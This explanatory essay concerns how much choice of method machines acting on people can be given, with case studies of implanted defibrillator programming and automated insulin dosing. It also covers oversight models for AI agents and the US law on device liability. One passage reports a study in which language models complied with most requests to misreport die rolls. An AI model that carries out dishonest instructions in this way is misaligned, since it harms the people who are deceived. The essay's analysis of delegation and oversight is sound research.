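# Machines that act on people: how much choice of method they can be given, and who answers for harm

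## The parties, the task and the freedom to choose a method

Some machines carry out tasks that directly affect a person's body or liberty. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and shocks the heart to stop it. An insulin pump with a glucose sensor adjusts its wearer's insulin through the night. Police forces send robots towards armed suspects. Armies use software to help pick targets, or they build autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. In each case a human sets the task and the machine works out some part of how to do it. How much the machine may decide, and who answers when someone is harmed, are old questions about delegation. Patients have long put them to surgeons, and courts to police chiefs. Machines make these questions harder, partly because a machine can act faster than anyone can monitor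 it.

### Five roles

A drug pump at a hospital bedside involves five roles. The pump is the *machine*. Its *maker* is the company that designed and built it, and trained its software if the software learned from data. The doctor who prescribes the drug and decides what the pump may do is the *assigning party*, meaning whoever sets the machine's task and the limits within which it may carry out that task. The nurse who starts the pump and responds to its alarms is the *operator*. The patient, on whom the machine acts, is the *affected person*.

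One person can hold several of these roles. Someone with diabetes who sets her own insulin pump is the assigning party, the operator and the affected person, so she bears the result if she picks a bad setting. In the hospital, different people hold these roles, because the doctor grants the permission and an overdose harms the patient. The patient has at least agreed to treatment, whereas a suspect facing a police robot has not agreed to anything, and an air strike can kill people the commander never knew were there.

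Writing on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on someone's behalf, often leaves out the person affected. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, ranks agents by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its main claim, a useful one, is that autonomy is a design decision, so a maker can build a very capable agent and still have it consult the user before every action. But the user here is whoever issued the request, and the levels include no role for the person the machine acts on, such as a patient receiving a drug from a pump.

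### Latitude

*Latitude* is the range of methods, timings and targets among which a machine may choose without asking. Suppose the doctor gives the bedside pump one of three orders:

- (a) Give 2 units at noon.
- (b) Keep a reading from the patient's sensor within a set range, using at most 2 units an hour.
- (c) Keep the patient stable by any suitable means.

The doctor knows the amount and time of the noon dose, and the total, but she can't be sure how the patient will respond or whether the pump will work. The pump gives the dose without human help, yet it has no latitude. In *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, Simmler and Frischknecht (2020) distinguish how much of a task a machine performs from how independently it performs it. They point out that every self-driving car automates all of the driving, but one car always turns the same inputs into the same outputs while another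 learns and changes its behaviour.

A real class of medical device works to a range order. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives makers of these devices non-binding recommendations. A sensor measures something in the patient, an algorithm compares the measurement with a target and works out a dose, a pump delivers it, and the cycle repeats. Some anaesthesia machines set doses this way from brain signals, and some drips do so from blood pressure.

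Under this order the doctor can predict the limits on the dose, but not the exact dose at three in the morning. The pump will give between 0 and 48 units over 24 hours, and at most 8 between visits if a nurse checks every four hours. By signing the order, she approves every schedule that fits under the cap, including the worst one. So a sensible cap is one the patient would survive if the pump ran at that rate until somebody noticed.

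Several things could push the pump that high. The FDA lists sensors that drift or pick up movement, patients who eat or change position, other drugs, and a sensitivity to the drug that shifts over the day. The sensor may also only estimate what the machine is meant to control. For example, a machine that controls the oxygen in a newborn's arterial blood may have to rely on a pulse oximeter. Drugs also have effects that the sensor doesn't measure. Anaesthetics can lower blood pressure, so a patient's pressure could fall while the machine kept the depth of sleep in range, even though nothing had malfunctioned and the machine had broken no limit.

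Under the open order, "by any suitable means", the doctor can no longer state the bounds, because suitable means might include a second drug, a sedative or a strap. The word "stable" also leaves the machine to decide which reading matters. The FDA asks makers to declare whether a device will itself determine the treatment's objective, such as the target level. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes more generally that vague instructions in ordinary language give an agent more discretion over how it does the task. What the order permits also depends on the hardware. A pump with a single syringe can do little beyond changing the dose, but if the same software were connected to the drug cabinet and the ventilator, the same order would permit far more.

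Vagueness may also change what assigning parties ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people watch die rolls in private and paid them a cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting a higher number than they saw. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were when they had to write a rule telling a machine which number to report for each roll. About 50% were honest when they chose example data to train the machine, and about 15% were when they only turned a dial between accuracy and profit.

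The stakes were pennies and nobody got hurt. Loose wording alone does not seem to produce the effect, since participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for cheating about a quarter of the time, roughly as often as those who wrote explicit rules. The dial let participants order a result without naming the act that brings it about. In the same way, a short-staffed hospital that would never write "sedate the restless patients" might well raise a setting marked "quiet nights".

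### Ways to narrow it

A *limit* is anything fixed beforehand that narrows latitude. The simplest is a list of permitted means, such as one drug given through one line. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), on access rules for AI agents, describes the same approach, in which a person delegates only some of the actions open to them. The drawback is that the machine can't use a better method that nobody listed. For example, if blood sugar falls too far, a pump that is only allowed to lower it can do nothing but stop.

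Listing forbidden methods sacrifices less of the benefit but also provides less protection. When Köbis and colleagues passed requests for outright cheating to four language models, since superseded, three complied 98% of the time and the other 79%. The most effective warning they tried was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the user's own instruction. General reminders about fairness and honesty were less effective. A ban therefore seems to work best when it names the forbidden act, so it offers little protection against methods nobody foresaw.

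Numerical caps don't depend on the machine's judgement. The FDA asks makers of drug-delivering devices to explain how the design keeps within the limits on the drug's label, such as the maximum rate and cumulative amount. A cap does the most harm in an emergency, when a patient who needs 3 units gets only 2.

Permission can be limited by place or time. *Overlaying Governance* gives the example of an employee who lets an agent read her mail only while it operates inside the company network. The order for the pump might likewise lapse after a day or outside the ward. Treatment would then stop until someone renewed the order, or while the patient was in the corridor on the way to a scan.

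Conditions for starting and stopping a machine depend on facts about the patient or the equipment. The FDA calls them entrance and exit criteria, and adds a fallback mode, which a device enters when it detects a fault. Strict entrance criteria delay treatment while the machine confirms that they are met. Stopping can also cause harm. If a drug pump switches itself off, a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug can die, even if the pump shut down as designed.

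That is one reason to prefer a *hand-over*, a rule that makes the machine stop and pass the decision to a human in stated circumstances. In the scheme of *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), the machine acts inside its authorised range, asks at the boundary, and either escalates or abstains outside it. In a more elaborate version, the more severe an act is, the more certain the machine must be that it is authorised. A hand-over delays the decision until a human has arrived and understood the case, and it tends to send humans the hard cases, about patients they haven't been following closely.

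*Prior approval* is the strictest control, since a human must agree to each act before the machine carries it out. If the range-keeping pump adjusts its dose every five minutes, it makes 288 requests a day, and a ward with twelve pumps produces 3,456. A nurse would either do nothing else or approve them without looking. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of delegating. Prior approval suits rare, grave acts that can wait, and an institution can require several people to agree to the gravest. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) would put tighter limits on authority wherever an act can't be undone, which covers most of what a machine does to a body.

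Under *supervision* the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. This slows the work very little, but it gives less protection than it appears to. The FDA warns that users may become complacent, trust the automation without checking it, lose track of how the patient is doing, and lose skills because the machine always makes the decision. There is also no settled number of machines that one person can watch, and Tomašev and colleagues treat it as something to establish for each kind of task. A stop button only helps when the harm develops slowly enough for someone to press it in time.

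Review afterwards doesn't slow the machine and can reveal patterns that no single dose would show, but it comes too late for a patient already harmed. Baum and colleagues would write down rules, values and hand-over triggers before the machine starts, have a human intervene when a trigger fires, and inspect the machine's actions at the end to correct the rules for next time. They concede that this can become a formality, with tidy records and no control. The combination still seems the most workable of these options for a machine that acts hundreds of times a day, and institutions already manage much of their human staff that way.

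### Consent and legal power

Acting on a particular person also needs a justification, which these limits don't provide. For most medical machines, that justification is consent. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) breaks a person's consent to a robot into parts that software could check: the kinds of action allowed, the places (down to regions of the body), the period, any exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the permission on to another machine, which it may not do by default.

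In Haklidir's example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The robot nurse passes a medicine to a pharmacy robot, which passes it to a bedside robot, which is about to administer it three hours later. Haklidir scores the situation on irreversibility, elapsed time, length of the chain and vagueness of the original words. The score is 0.495, above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask again. Moving a pillow would score 0.215, so the robot could go ahead. The weights are invented for illustration, so the scores are not precise, but the underlying rule is sound. A machine acting under consent may vary its method within what the person understood and accepted, but it must ask again before doing a new kind of act.

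By that standard a patient can consent to the range order, because the patient can weigh "up to 2 units an hour". Agreeing to "any suitable means" is closer to trusting the doctor than to accepting an act. The patient can also withdraw consent, but withdrawing it doesn't remove a dose already in the blood, so the right to withdraw protects the patient less the faster the machine acts.

Police and soldiers mostly rely on legal powers instead, such as an officer's power to arrest someone who objects. Sahlgren and Laitinen's *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?* counts physically blocking a person and forcing a choice on them as violations of autonomy, unless something overrides the objection in the particular case. A legal power is meant to be such an override, and the affected person can't narrow it or call it off.

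In one respect this allows more variation in method than consent does, because an officer can go from talking to gripping an arm to handcuffs without the suspect's permission. But the law commonly requires force to be necessary and proportionate to the situation, which can change quickly. A method that was lawful when the commander approved it may be unlawful a second later, once the suspect has dropped the knife. A list or cap fixed in advance can't determine whether a method will be lawful when it is used, and an order to arrest someone "by any suitable means" adds nothing to what the law already permits. Unlike the patient, the suspect isn't asked and can't refuse, so the limits other people set are the suspect's only protection.

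### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the range-keeping pump's sensor drifts, the pump runs at its cap for four hours, and the patient suffers lasting damage. The question of who is responsible could mean four different things.

It could mean who or what caused the harm. The pump, the faulty sensor, the doctor's choice of cap and the nurse's four-hour round all did. Something can cause harm in this sense without having a mind or being at fault.

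Asking who answers for a harm could mean asking who deserves blame. People usually deserve blame only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, about the risk. A nurse who silenced an alarm may meet these conditions, as may a manager at the manufacturer who had seen reports of drifting sensors, but the pump does not. Sahlgren and Laitinen argue that machines have no duties, and that designers have a duty to make machines that meet the standards for how they ought to be. When a harm calls for someone to blame but no human meets the conditions either, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides this gap into several distinct problems.

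Answering for harm could mean owing compensation, which the law often requires without proof that the party was at fault. Under product liability, a maker may have to pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness, and under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong.

Or it could mean who owes the patient an account of what happened, an acknowledgement or apology where one is due, and corrected settings before the pump runs again. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever set the machine's rules owes such an answer even when faultless. The answer may be a justification (the cap was right) or an excuse (the cap was wrong, but nobody could have known), and the person can be blamed only if both fail. They consider an objection from the philosopher David Shoemaker that a person can't answer for a harm she had no chance to foresee. They reply that she had an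 earlier chance, when she decided what precautions to take.

On this view, the patient is still entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the pump did what it did. The doctor's answer doesn't excuse the maker from giving one, since each can owe a full account of the same harm. Baum and colleagues developed this view for a single person who deploys an agent, and they say it needs further work when the deployer is an institution such as a hospital, a police force or a state.

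## Implanted defibrillators: a doctor sets when the machine may act

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small battery-powered device placed under the skin of the chest, with one or more wires (leads) running into the heart. Cardiologists implant it in people at high risk of sudden cardiac arrest. For months or years it may only monitor heartbeats. When the heart starts to race, the device must determine within seconds whether the rhythm is dangerous and, if so, treat it, usually with no doctor present. The doctor is the assigning party, the patient is the affected person, and nobody is operating the device when it delivers a shock.

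### From heartbeat to shock

A lead in one of the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, picks up the electrical signal of each beat, and the device measures the time between beats. At 200 beats a minute, this is 0.3 seconds. The doctor divides the fast rates into *zones*, for example 170 to 199 beats a minute and 200 or more, each with its own rules. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, the heart rate must first stay above a set limit for a set duration before the device can give any therapy.

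That duration can be a number of seconds or a count of beats. An older setting required 18 of the last 24 beats to be fast, and a newer one requires 30 of 40. At a steady 200 beats a minute, the older setting takes at least 5.4 seconds to meet and the newer one at least 9. The count allows for a few missed beats because the device fails to detect some when the signal is weak and uneven, as it is in the worst rhythms.

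Heart rate alone doesn't show where a fast rhythm starts. In *ventricular fibrillation* the ventricles quiver and pump almost no blood. In *ventricular tachycardia* they beat fast but in an organised way, and the patient may collapse or feel almost nothing. The ventricles can also beat fast in response to signals from the upper chambers, as in atrial fibrillation (a chaotic rhythm in those chambers) or when the patient runs up the stairs, and then the device doesn't need to act.

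In the slower zones, the device can run further checks. It tests whether the heart rate rose suddenly, because exercise raises it gradually. It also tests whether the gaps between beats are even, because they are uneven in atrial fibrillation. Some models compare the shape of the signal with the patient's normal beat. Models with a second lead in an upper chamber can also compare the timing of beats in the upper and lower chambers.

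If the rhythm still counts as dangerous, the device treats it. The milder therapy is *antitachycardia pacing*, a short burst of electrical pulses slightly faster than the tachycardia, which can break the circuit that sustains it. The stronger one is a shock, which is painful if the patient is awake. In *T-wave loop area from a pre-implant 12-lead ECG is associated with appropriate ICD shocks*, a study of patients with devices from three makers, the usual order for ventricular tachycardia was 6 to 12 cycles of pacing, then shocks at full energy. For fibrillation, the devices prepared a shock immediately and, where possible, paced while they charged. After each attempt, an ICD checks the rhythm again and either stops or moves to the next therapy on its list.

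### What the doctor decides beforehand

Even a cardiologist on call couldn't read the trace and approve each shock in time, because fibrillation stops the circulation, causing loss of consciousness within seconds and death within minutes. The doctor instead sets in advance the heart rate at which each zone begins, how long the device must wait, which checks it runs, and which therapies it gives in what order. This leaves the device very little latitude. It determines when to act under these settings, using only the therapies the doctor has programmed.

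Some patients stay awake during ventricular tachycardia, so there is slightly more room to ask them before treating it. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes that patients confirm therapy through a mobile app. This would be a limited form of prior approval, and it could spare some people a painful shock for a rhythm that was about to stop by itself. But if the device waits too long, the patient can faint and get hurt, so the app would presumably have to treat no response as approval.

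If the doctor sets a low rate limit and a short delay, the defibrillator catches nearly every dangerous rhythm early, but it also treats many rhythms that would have done no harm. Doctors long favoured fast treatment. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*, a review from October 2026, describes the traditional assumption that every rapid ventricular rhythm needs immediate therapy.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

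Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that assumption in MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial published in 2012. The American College of Cardiology summarises its design and results in *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy*. The 1,500 patients averaged 63 years old and had weak hearts but no history of ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation. Each received a new device, randomly assigned to follow one of three sets of rules. Therapy counted as *inappropriate* if the rhythm that triggered it had not started in the ventricles.

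| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| 170–199 beats a minute | treat after 2.5 s | monitor only | treat after 60 s |
| 200–249 beats a minute | treat after 1 s | treat after 2.5 s | treat after 12 s |
| 250 beats a minute or more | treat after 1 s | treat after 2.5 s | treat after 2.5 s |
| Any inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Inappropriate pacing | 17% | 2% | 3% |
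| Inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Any appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Appropriate shock | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

The main result was the hazard ratio for a first inappropriate therapy, which, compared with conventional settings, was 0.21 in the high-rate arm (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34) and 0.24 in the delayed arm (0.15 to 0.40). A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, so patients in the high-rate arm had their first inappropriate therapy at about a fifth of the conventional rate. Nearly all of the reduction was in pacing. *Optimal Strategies* mistakenly reports the 0.21 as a fall in inappropriate shocks, but the difference in shocks alone was small enough to be due to chance.

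Appropriate therapy also fell, from 22% of patients to 9% and 6%, and fainting did not become more common. Many of the slower tachycardias must therefore have stopped by themselves. Conventional devices had identified these rhythms correctly but treated them unnecessarily, and would have recorded each treatment as a success.

There were 34 deaths under conventional settings, 16 in the high-rate arm and 21 in the delayed arm. The hazard ratio for death was 0.45 in the high-rate arm (0.24 to 0.85, p = 0.01) and 0.56 in the delayed arm (0.30 to 1.02, p = 0.06). The second result fell just short of statistical significance, because its interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. In the trial, narrower conditions for acting prevented a great deal of unneeded therapy without visible harm. Fewer patients died in the high-rate arm, though it is less clear why.

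One proposed explanation is that shocks injure the heart. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction after Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that an analysis of an earlier trial, MADIT II, linked inappropriate shocks to a doubled risk of death. Shocks can weaken the heart muscle, set off new rhythm disturbances and dislodge clots. But sicker patients also have more atrial fibrillation, which causes many inappropriate shocks, so their illness may account for some of the increased risk. Shocks were also about equally common in the arms of MADIT-RIT, so they can't explain much of the gap there.

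The American College of Cardiology suggests that the pacing itself may have done harm. This explanation fits better, since pacing changed most, and pacing can speed up a tachycardia or turn it into fibrillation. It doesn't fit perfectly, because the delayed arm had about as little pacing as the high-rate arm but a smaller fall in deaths, though the two arms differed by only five deaths. Chance may also have exaggerated the benefit, since death was a secondary outcome and the numbers were small. The College calls the results hypothesis-generating.

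Other studies support waiting longer before treatment, whatever its effect on survival. In ADVANCE III, requiring 30 of 40 beats to be fast, instead of 18 of 24, reduced inappropriate shocks without increasing fainting. In PREPARE, an earlier study described in *Wearing Protection*, 9% of patients with less aggressive settings received a shock in their first year, compared with 17% of the others. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports on a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated nothing below 220 beats a minute. The registry's investigators attributed no deaths to these settings, but without a randomised comparison group they could have missed a small excess.

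The benefit of a higher limit also depends on how many leads the device has. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks in single versus dual chamber cardioverter-defibrillator*, a later analysis of a trial called OPTION, compared limits of 170 and 200 beats a minute. Among patients whose device had a lead only in the ventricle, a smaller share received inappropriate shocks at the higher limit. The limit made no difference when a second lead monitored an upper chamber, perhaps because those devices were already better at telling the rhythms apart.

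### Programming guidance in 2026

Guidance is still based on the Heart Rhythm Society's 2015 consensus statement on programming and testing ICDs, issued jointly with heart-rhythm societies from other continents. An appendix translates the statement's 32 recommendations into settings for each maker's devices. Cardiologists need this because one maker's device counts seconds where another's counts beats. The *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) revised the appendix.

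Doctors have only partly adopted the trial's settings. In Italy, the use of high-rate settings had grown by 2023 but was still modest. According to *Survival benefit of primary prevention implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator/cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator*, a Japanese registry study from 2025, the recommendation since MADIT-RIT has been to start pacing and shocks at 200 to 250 beats a minute. From 170 up to that threshold, the device should either wait 60 seconds before treating or only monitor. In *Comparable Efficacy in Ischemic and Non-Ischemic ICD Recipients for the Primary Prevention of Sudden Cardiac Death*, doctors gave every patient the delayed arm's settings and the longer beat count. These recommendations are mainly for people who, like those in the trial, have never had a dangerous ventricular rhythm. For patients who have survived one, doctors adapt the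 zones to the recorded rhythm.

A device implanted in 2010 keeps its 2010 limits, despite the new guidance, until somebody changes them. In *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, one centre applied the newer settings to both new and existing devices. Its patients had fewer inappropriate therapies than earlier patients, with similar rates of fainting and death. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary therapy* reports that 7% of patients receive inappropriate shocks over four years under modern programming.

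### A wrong shock and a missed one

If a patient's atrial fibrillation drives her ventricles to 180 beats a minute, her implanted defibrillator may shock her. The device stores its settings and a recording of the episode, so a cardiologist can usually reconstruct what happened. Who answers for the shock depends largely on what the recording shows.

If the device was set to treat any heart rate above 170 beats per minute after 2.5 seconds, it worked as the doctor had programmed it. The doctor's responsibility then depends on whether a competent cardiologist would have chosen those settings at the time. In 2011 they were conventional. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) still described the best programming as poorly defined. A doctor who chose those settings in 2026 would need a reason specific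 to this patient, and so would a doctor who has seen her every year and left the old settings in place.

If instead a cracked lead produced electrical noise that the device registered as 300 beats a minute, the doctor's zones did not cause the shock. The crack suggests a defect in manufacture or design, for which the maker would be responsible.

Responsibility is harder to divide between maker and doctor when one of the checks misclassifies a rhythm. Suppose a device mistakes a ventricular tachycardia for atrial fibrillation and withholds a shock that the patient needed. The maker designed the check, but the doctor decided whether to switch it on, as the doctors in the Japanese registry did. Makers also influence the zones because they choose the factory settings, which a busy clinic may leave unchanged.

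Sometimes nobody is at fault when a defibrillator doesn't shock a patient who needed it. For example, a patient may collapse from a tachycardia at 165 beats a minute that a working device left untreated because the rate was below the limit the doctor had chosen on good evidence. On Baum and colleagues' view, the doctor still owes the patient an explanation, which in this case is that lower limits produce more unneeded therapy and may cause more deaths. That justifies the setting, but it doesn't compensate the patient for the injuries.

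### Two routes to market

In the United States, a patient who blames the maker faces a further obstacle. Product liability is mostly state law, but the federal Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to set safety requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Lawyers call this displacement of state law preemption. Its extent depends on how the device reached the market.

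New high-risk devices have had two routes to market. Under premarket approval, the maker submits evidence that the device is safe and effective, and the FDA's review took an average of 1,200 hours. Under 510(k), the maker shows only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the review took an average of 20 hours. In 2005 the FDA authorised 3,148 devices through 510(k) and 32 through premarket approval.

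In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court considered a device cleared by the quick route. Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker with a Medtronic lead. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market, but stressed that it was not endorsing the lead's safety. The pacemaker failed in December 1990, and Lohr needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. The Court let her claims proceed because the FDA had never required the lead to take any particular form. The vote was 9–0 on the design claims and 5–4 on the manufacturing and warning claims, according to the Federalist Society.

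*Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) concerned premarket approval, the strict route, and the Court reached the opposite result by 8 votes to 1. Charles Riegel's doctor was widening a blocked artery with a balloon catheter that had this approval. The label advised against using it in arteries like his and set a pressure limit of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst. Riegel was put on life support and had emergency bypass surgery. The Court held that premarket approval imposes federal requirements on the particular device, since the maker must build it almost exactly as approved. A state-law duty to design or label it differently would add to those requirements, so the Riegels' claims failed.

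ICDs go through premarket approval, so *Riegel* applies to them, but it protects only the maker. A patient can still sue a doctor for careless programming. That may not help a patient harmed by a flaw in the approved design, because the doctor did nothing wrong and *Riegel* bars most claims against the maker.

### The argument over *Riegel*

The Court relied mainly on the wording of the statute, but Justice Scalia's opinion also defended the result. The FDA weighs a device's benefits to all patients against its risks. A jury meets one injured person, and the patients the design helped aren't in the courtroom. MADIT-RIT makes this argument stronger than it may sound. If a maker shipped its devices with a 60-second delay and a patient fainted during the fifty-eighth second, the jury would see the faint but could not meet the people the delay had spared.

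In dissent, Justice Ginsburg replied that Congress had passed the statute after a contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, injured many women. Congress wanted to protect patients, and she found no sign that it meant to take away their right to sue. The statute offers them no other compensation. The FDA can order a maker to repair, replace or refund a device, but a refund doesn't pay for an injury. She also quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who wrote that even thorough review can miss dangers that appear only with use. Justice Stevens voted with the majority because of the statute's text, but he thought the policy of sparing makers from juries came from the Court rather than Congress.

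Ginsburg's history seems the better account of what Congress intended. Scalia's point about juries also has merit, but it supports compensating patients without second-guessing the design. The statute doesn't provide for such compensation.

Some claims survive *Riegel*, which left states free to award damages where the maker broke a federal requirement, for example by building a device that departed from its approved specification. Lawyers call these parallel claims. An earlier ruling, *Buckman*, bars suits that accuse a maker of defrauding the FDA to get a device onto the market. In *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026), the Congressional Research Service calls the space left between the two rulings a "narrow gap". Within that gap, several courts have allowed suits by patients who alleged that a maker failed to report injuries and malfunctions to the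 FDA as federal rules require.

Courts reject most of these claims. Bloomberg Law's *Abbott Labs Eludes Kentucky State-Law Claims in Heart Valve Suit* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky dismissed claims over an Abbott heart valve in March 2026. Opponents of *Riegel* gained a new argument in 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A district court rejected that argument, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. This was predictable, because the *Riegel* majority had found the statute clear without relying on the FDA's reading.

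The Supreme Court reinforced the rule on June 25, 2026 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, a case about weedkiller. It held, 7 to 2, that federal approval of a pesticide label bars a state-law claim that the label should have carried a cancer warning. The pesticide statute's preemption clause is nearly identical to the one for medical devices, and the majority relied on *Riegel* to interpret it.

The decision may also affect parallel claims against device makers. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm that defends such makers, points to a footnote saying that the Court never considered these claims in *Riegel*, and urges defence lawyers to argue that *Riegel* doesn't authorise them. This looks overstated, because the *Riegel* opinion says expressly that the statute doesn't prevent damages for breaking FDA rules, though the Court declined to decide whether the Riegels had such a claim.

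## Automated insulin delivery: a machine that sets the dose

An implanted defibrillator determines when to act, but a doctor has already fixed the therapies it can deliver. An automated insulin system also determines how much of a drug to give, every few minutes. Most users have type 1 diabetes, in which the body no longer makes insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages nerves and blood vessels over years. A severe shortage can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within a day or so. Too much insulin makes glucose fall too low (hypoglycaemia), and the person can become confused, have a seizure or die.

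### One correction dose

The system is a closed loop, like the bedside pump that keeps a reading in range. Its glucose sensor sits under the skin, its algorithm runs on the pump or a phone, and the insulin enters through a small tube. The MiniMed 780G system adjusts insulin every five minutes, according to Medtronic (2026). Another algorithm, Control-IQ+, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and doses accordingly, as Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared* describes. Commercial algorithms are elaborate and often secret, but the basic calculation is one that people with diabetes also do by hand:

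dose = (reading − target) ÷ sensitivity factor − insulin still active

The reading and target are in milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and the sensitivity factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose. The last term subtracts insulin from earlier doses that is still working, because insulin under the skin acts for hours. Suppose the reading is 200, the target is 120 and one unit lowers glucose by 40. The rule gives 2 units. Five minutes later the reading will still be about 200, but the rule subtracts those 2 units and gives nothing more. Without that subtraction, the machine could give 2 units every five minutes, or 24 units in an hour.

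Now suppose the sensor is wrong. It reads 200, the true value is 120, and no insulin is active. The machine again works out (200 − 120) ÷ 40 − 0 = 2 units, and glucose falls by 80, to about 40. That is a dangerous low, although the algorithm and the pump both worked as designed. A cap of 1 unit would have left the person at about 80, which is safe. The same cap has different effects in other cases:

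| True glucose | Sensor reading | Result with no cap | Result with a cap of 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 200 | 2 units, falls to 40 | 1 unit, falls to 80 |
| 200 | 200 | 2 units, falls to 120 | 1 unit, falls to 160 |
| 360 | 360 | 6 units, falls to 120 | 1 unit, falls to 320 |
| 200 | 80 | no insulin, stays at 200 | no insulin, stays at 200 |

When a reading of 200 is correct, the cap does little harm, because 160 is still within the usual target range of 70 to 180. When a reading of 360 is correct, the cap does a lot of harm, because the person's glucose stays very high for hours and they may be developing ketoacidosis. In the last row, the sensor reads too low and the machine withholds insulin, so no cap can help.

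To protect the person, the cap must also limit the total amount of active insulin, or the total given over several hours. If it only limits each dose to 1 unit, the machine gives 1 unit, calculates five minutes later that 2 units are needed and 1 is active, and gives the other. Her glucose still falls to 40.

The same accident can happen with an accurate sensor. If the person has just been for a run, one unit might lower her glucose by 80 instead of 40. If she is at 200 and the machine gives 2 units, she would then fall to 40. This time the error is in the sensitivity factor, so it matters who chose that number.

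### Who chooses the settings

In most systems on the market, the clinician or the patient enters at least some of the settings. These can include the sensitivity factor, the background (*basal*) rate of insulin and the amount of insulin to give for each gram of carbohydrate. The user also counts and enters the carbohydrate in each meal. Engineers call this a *hybrid closed loop* because the machine manages insulin between meals but relies on the user to handle meals.

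The iLet, from the US company Beta Bionics, takes almost none of this from its user. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) describes how it works. Someone enters the user's body weight, and the machine starts dosing at once and keeps adapting to the data it receives. At meals, the user announces breakfast, lunch or dinner and picks "usual for me", "more" or "less", and the machine immediately gives about 75% of its estimated dose. The user can choose among three glucose targets (110, 120 or 130), but can't change a dose or give one by hand.

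The two designs also differ when the sensor's signal drops out. The Omnipod 5, a hybrid system, gives no more than a preprogrammed basal rate that a person approved once it has gone 20 minutes without sensor data, according to an FDA summary on the site of Innolitics, a consultancy. The iLet continues with a basal pattern that it worked out itself while it had data.

With a hybrid system, the doctor is the assigning party, much as with a defibrillator. With the iLet, the doctor decides whether this patient should have the device, and the maker has decided nearly everything else. If the machine overdoses someone, neither the doctor nor the patient can have picked a bad sensitivity factor, so the maker has more questions to answer. The user still has some influence, because she could get extra insulin by announcing a meal she doesn't intend to eat, and the low blood sugar that followed would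 be partly her doing.

### The iLet trial

Russell and colleagues studied 326 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 6 to 79, at 16 US centres. They randomly assigned 219 to use the iLet for 13 weeks and 107 to continue their usual insulin treatment plus a glucose sensor. The main outcome was glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure of average glucose over two or three months. The usual goal is below 7%.

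| | iLet | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Glycated haemoglobin, start | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Glycated haemoglobin, 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 65% | 54% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL (median) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Episodes of severe hypoglycaemia | 10, in 10 people | 3, in 2 people |
| Severe episodes per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

After adjustment, glycated haemoglobin was 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6), and users spent 2.6 more hours a day in the target range. This is a solid result for a machine that started with only the user's body weight. About 30% of the comparison group already used hybrid systems, and the benefit was larger when the investigators excluded people who had used one before the trial. The iLet's advantage over a hybrid system is therefore probably smaller than these figures.

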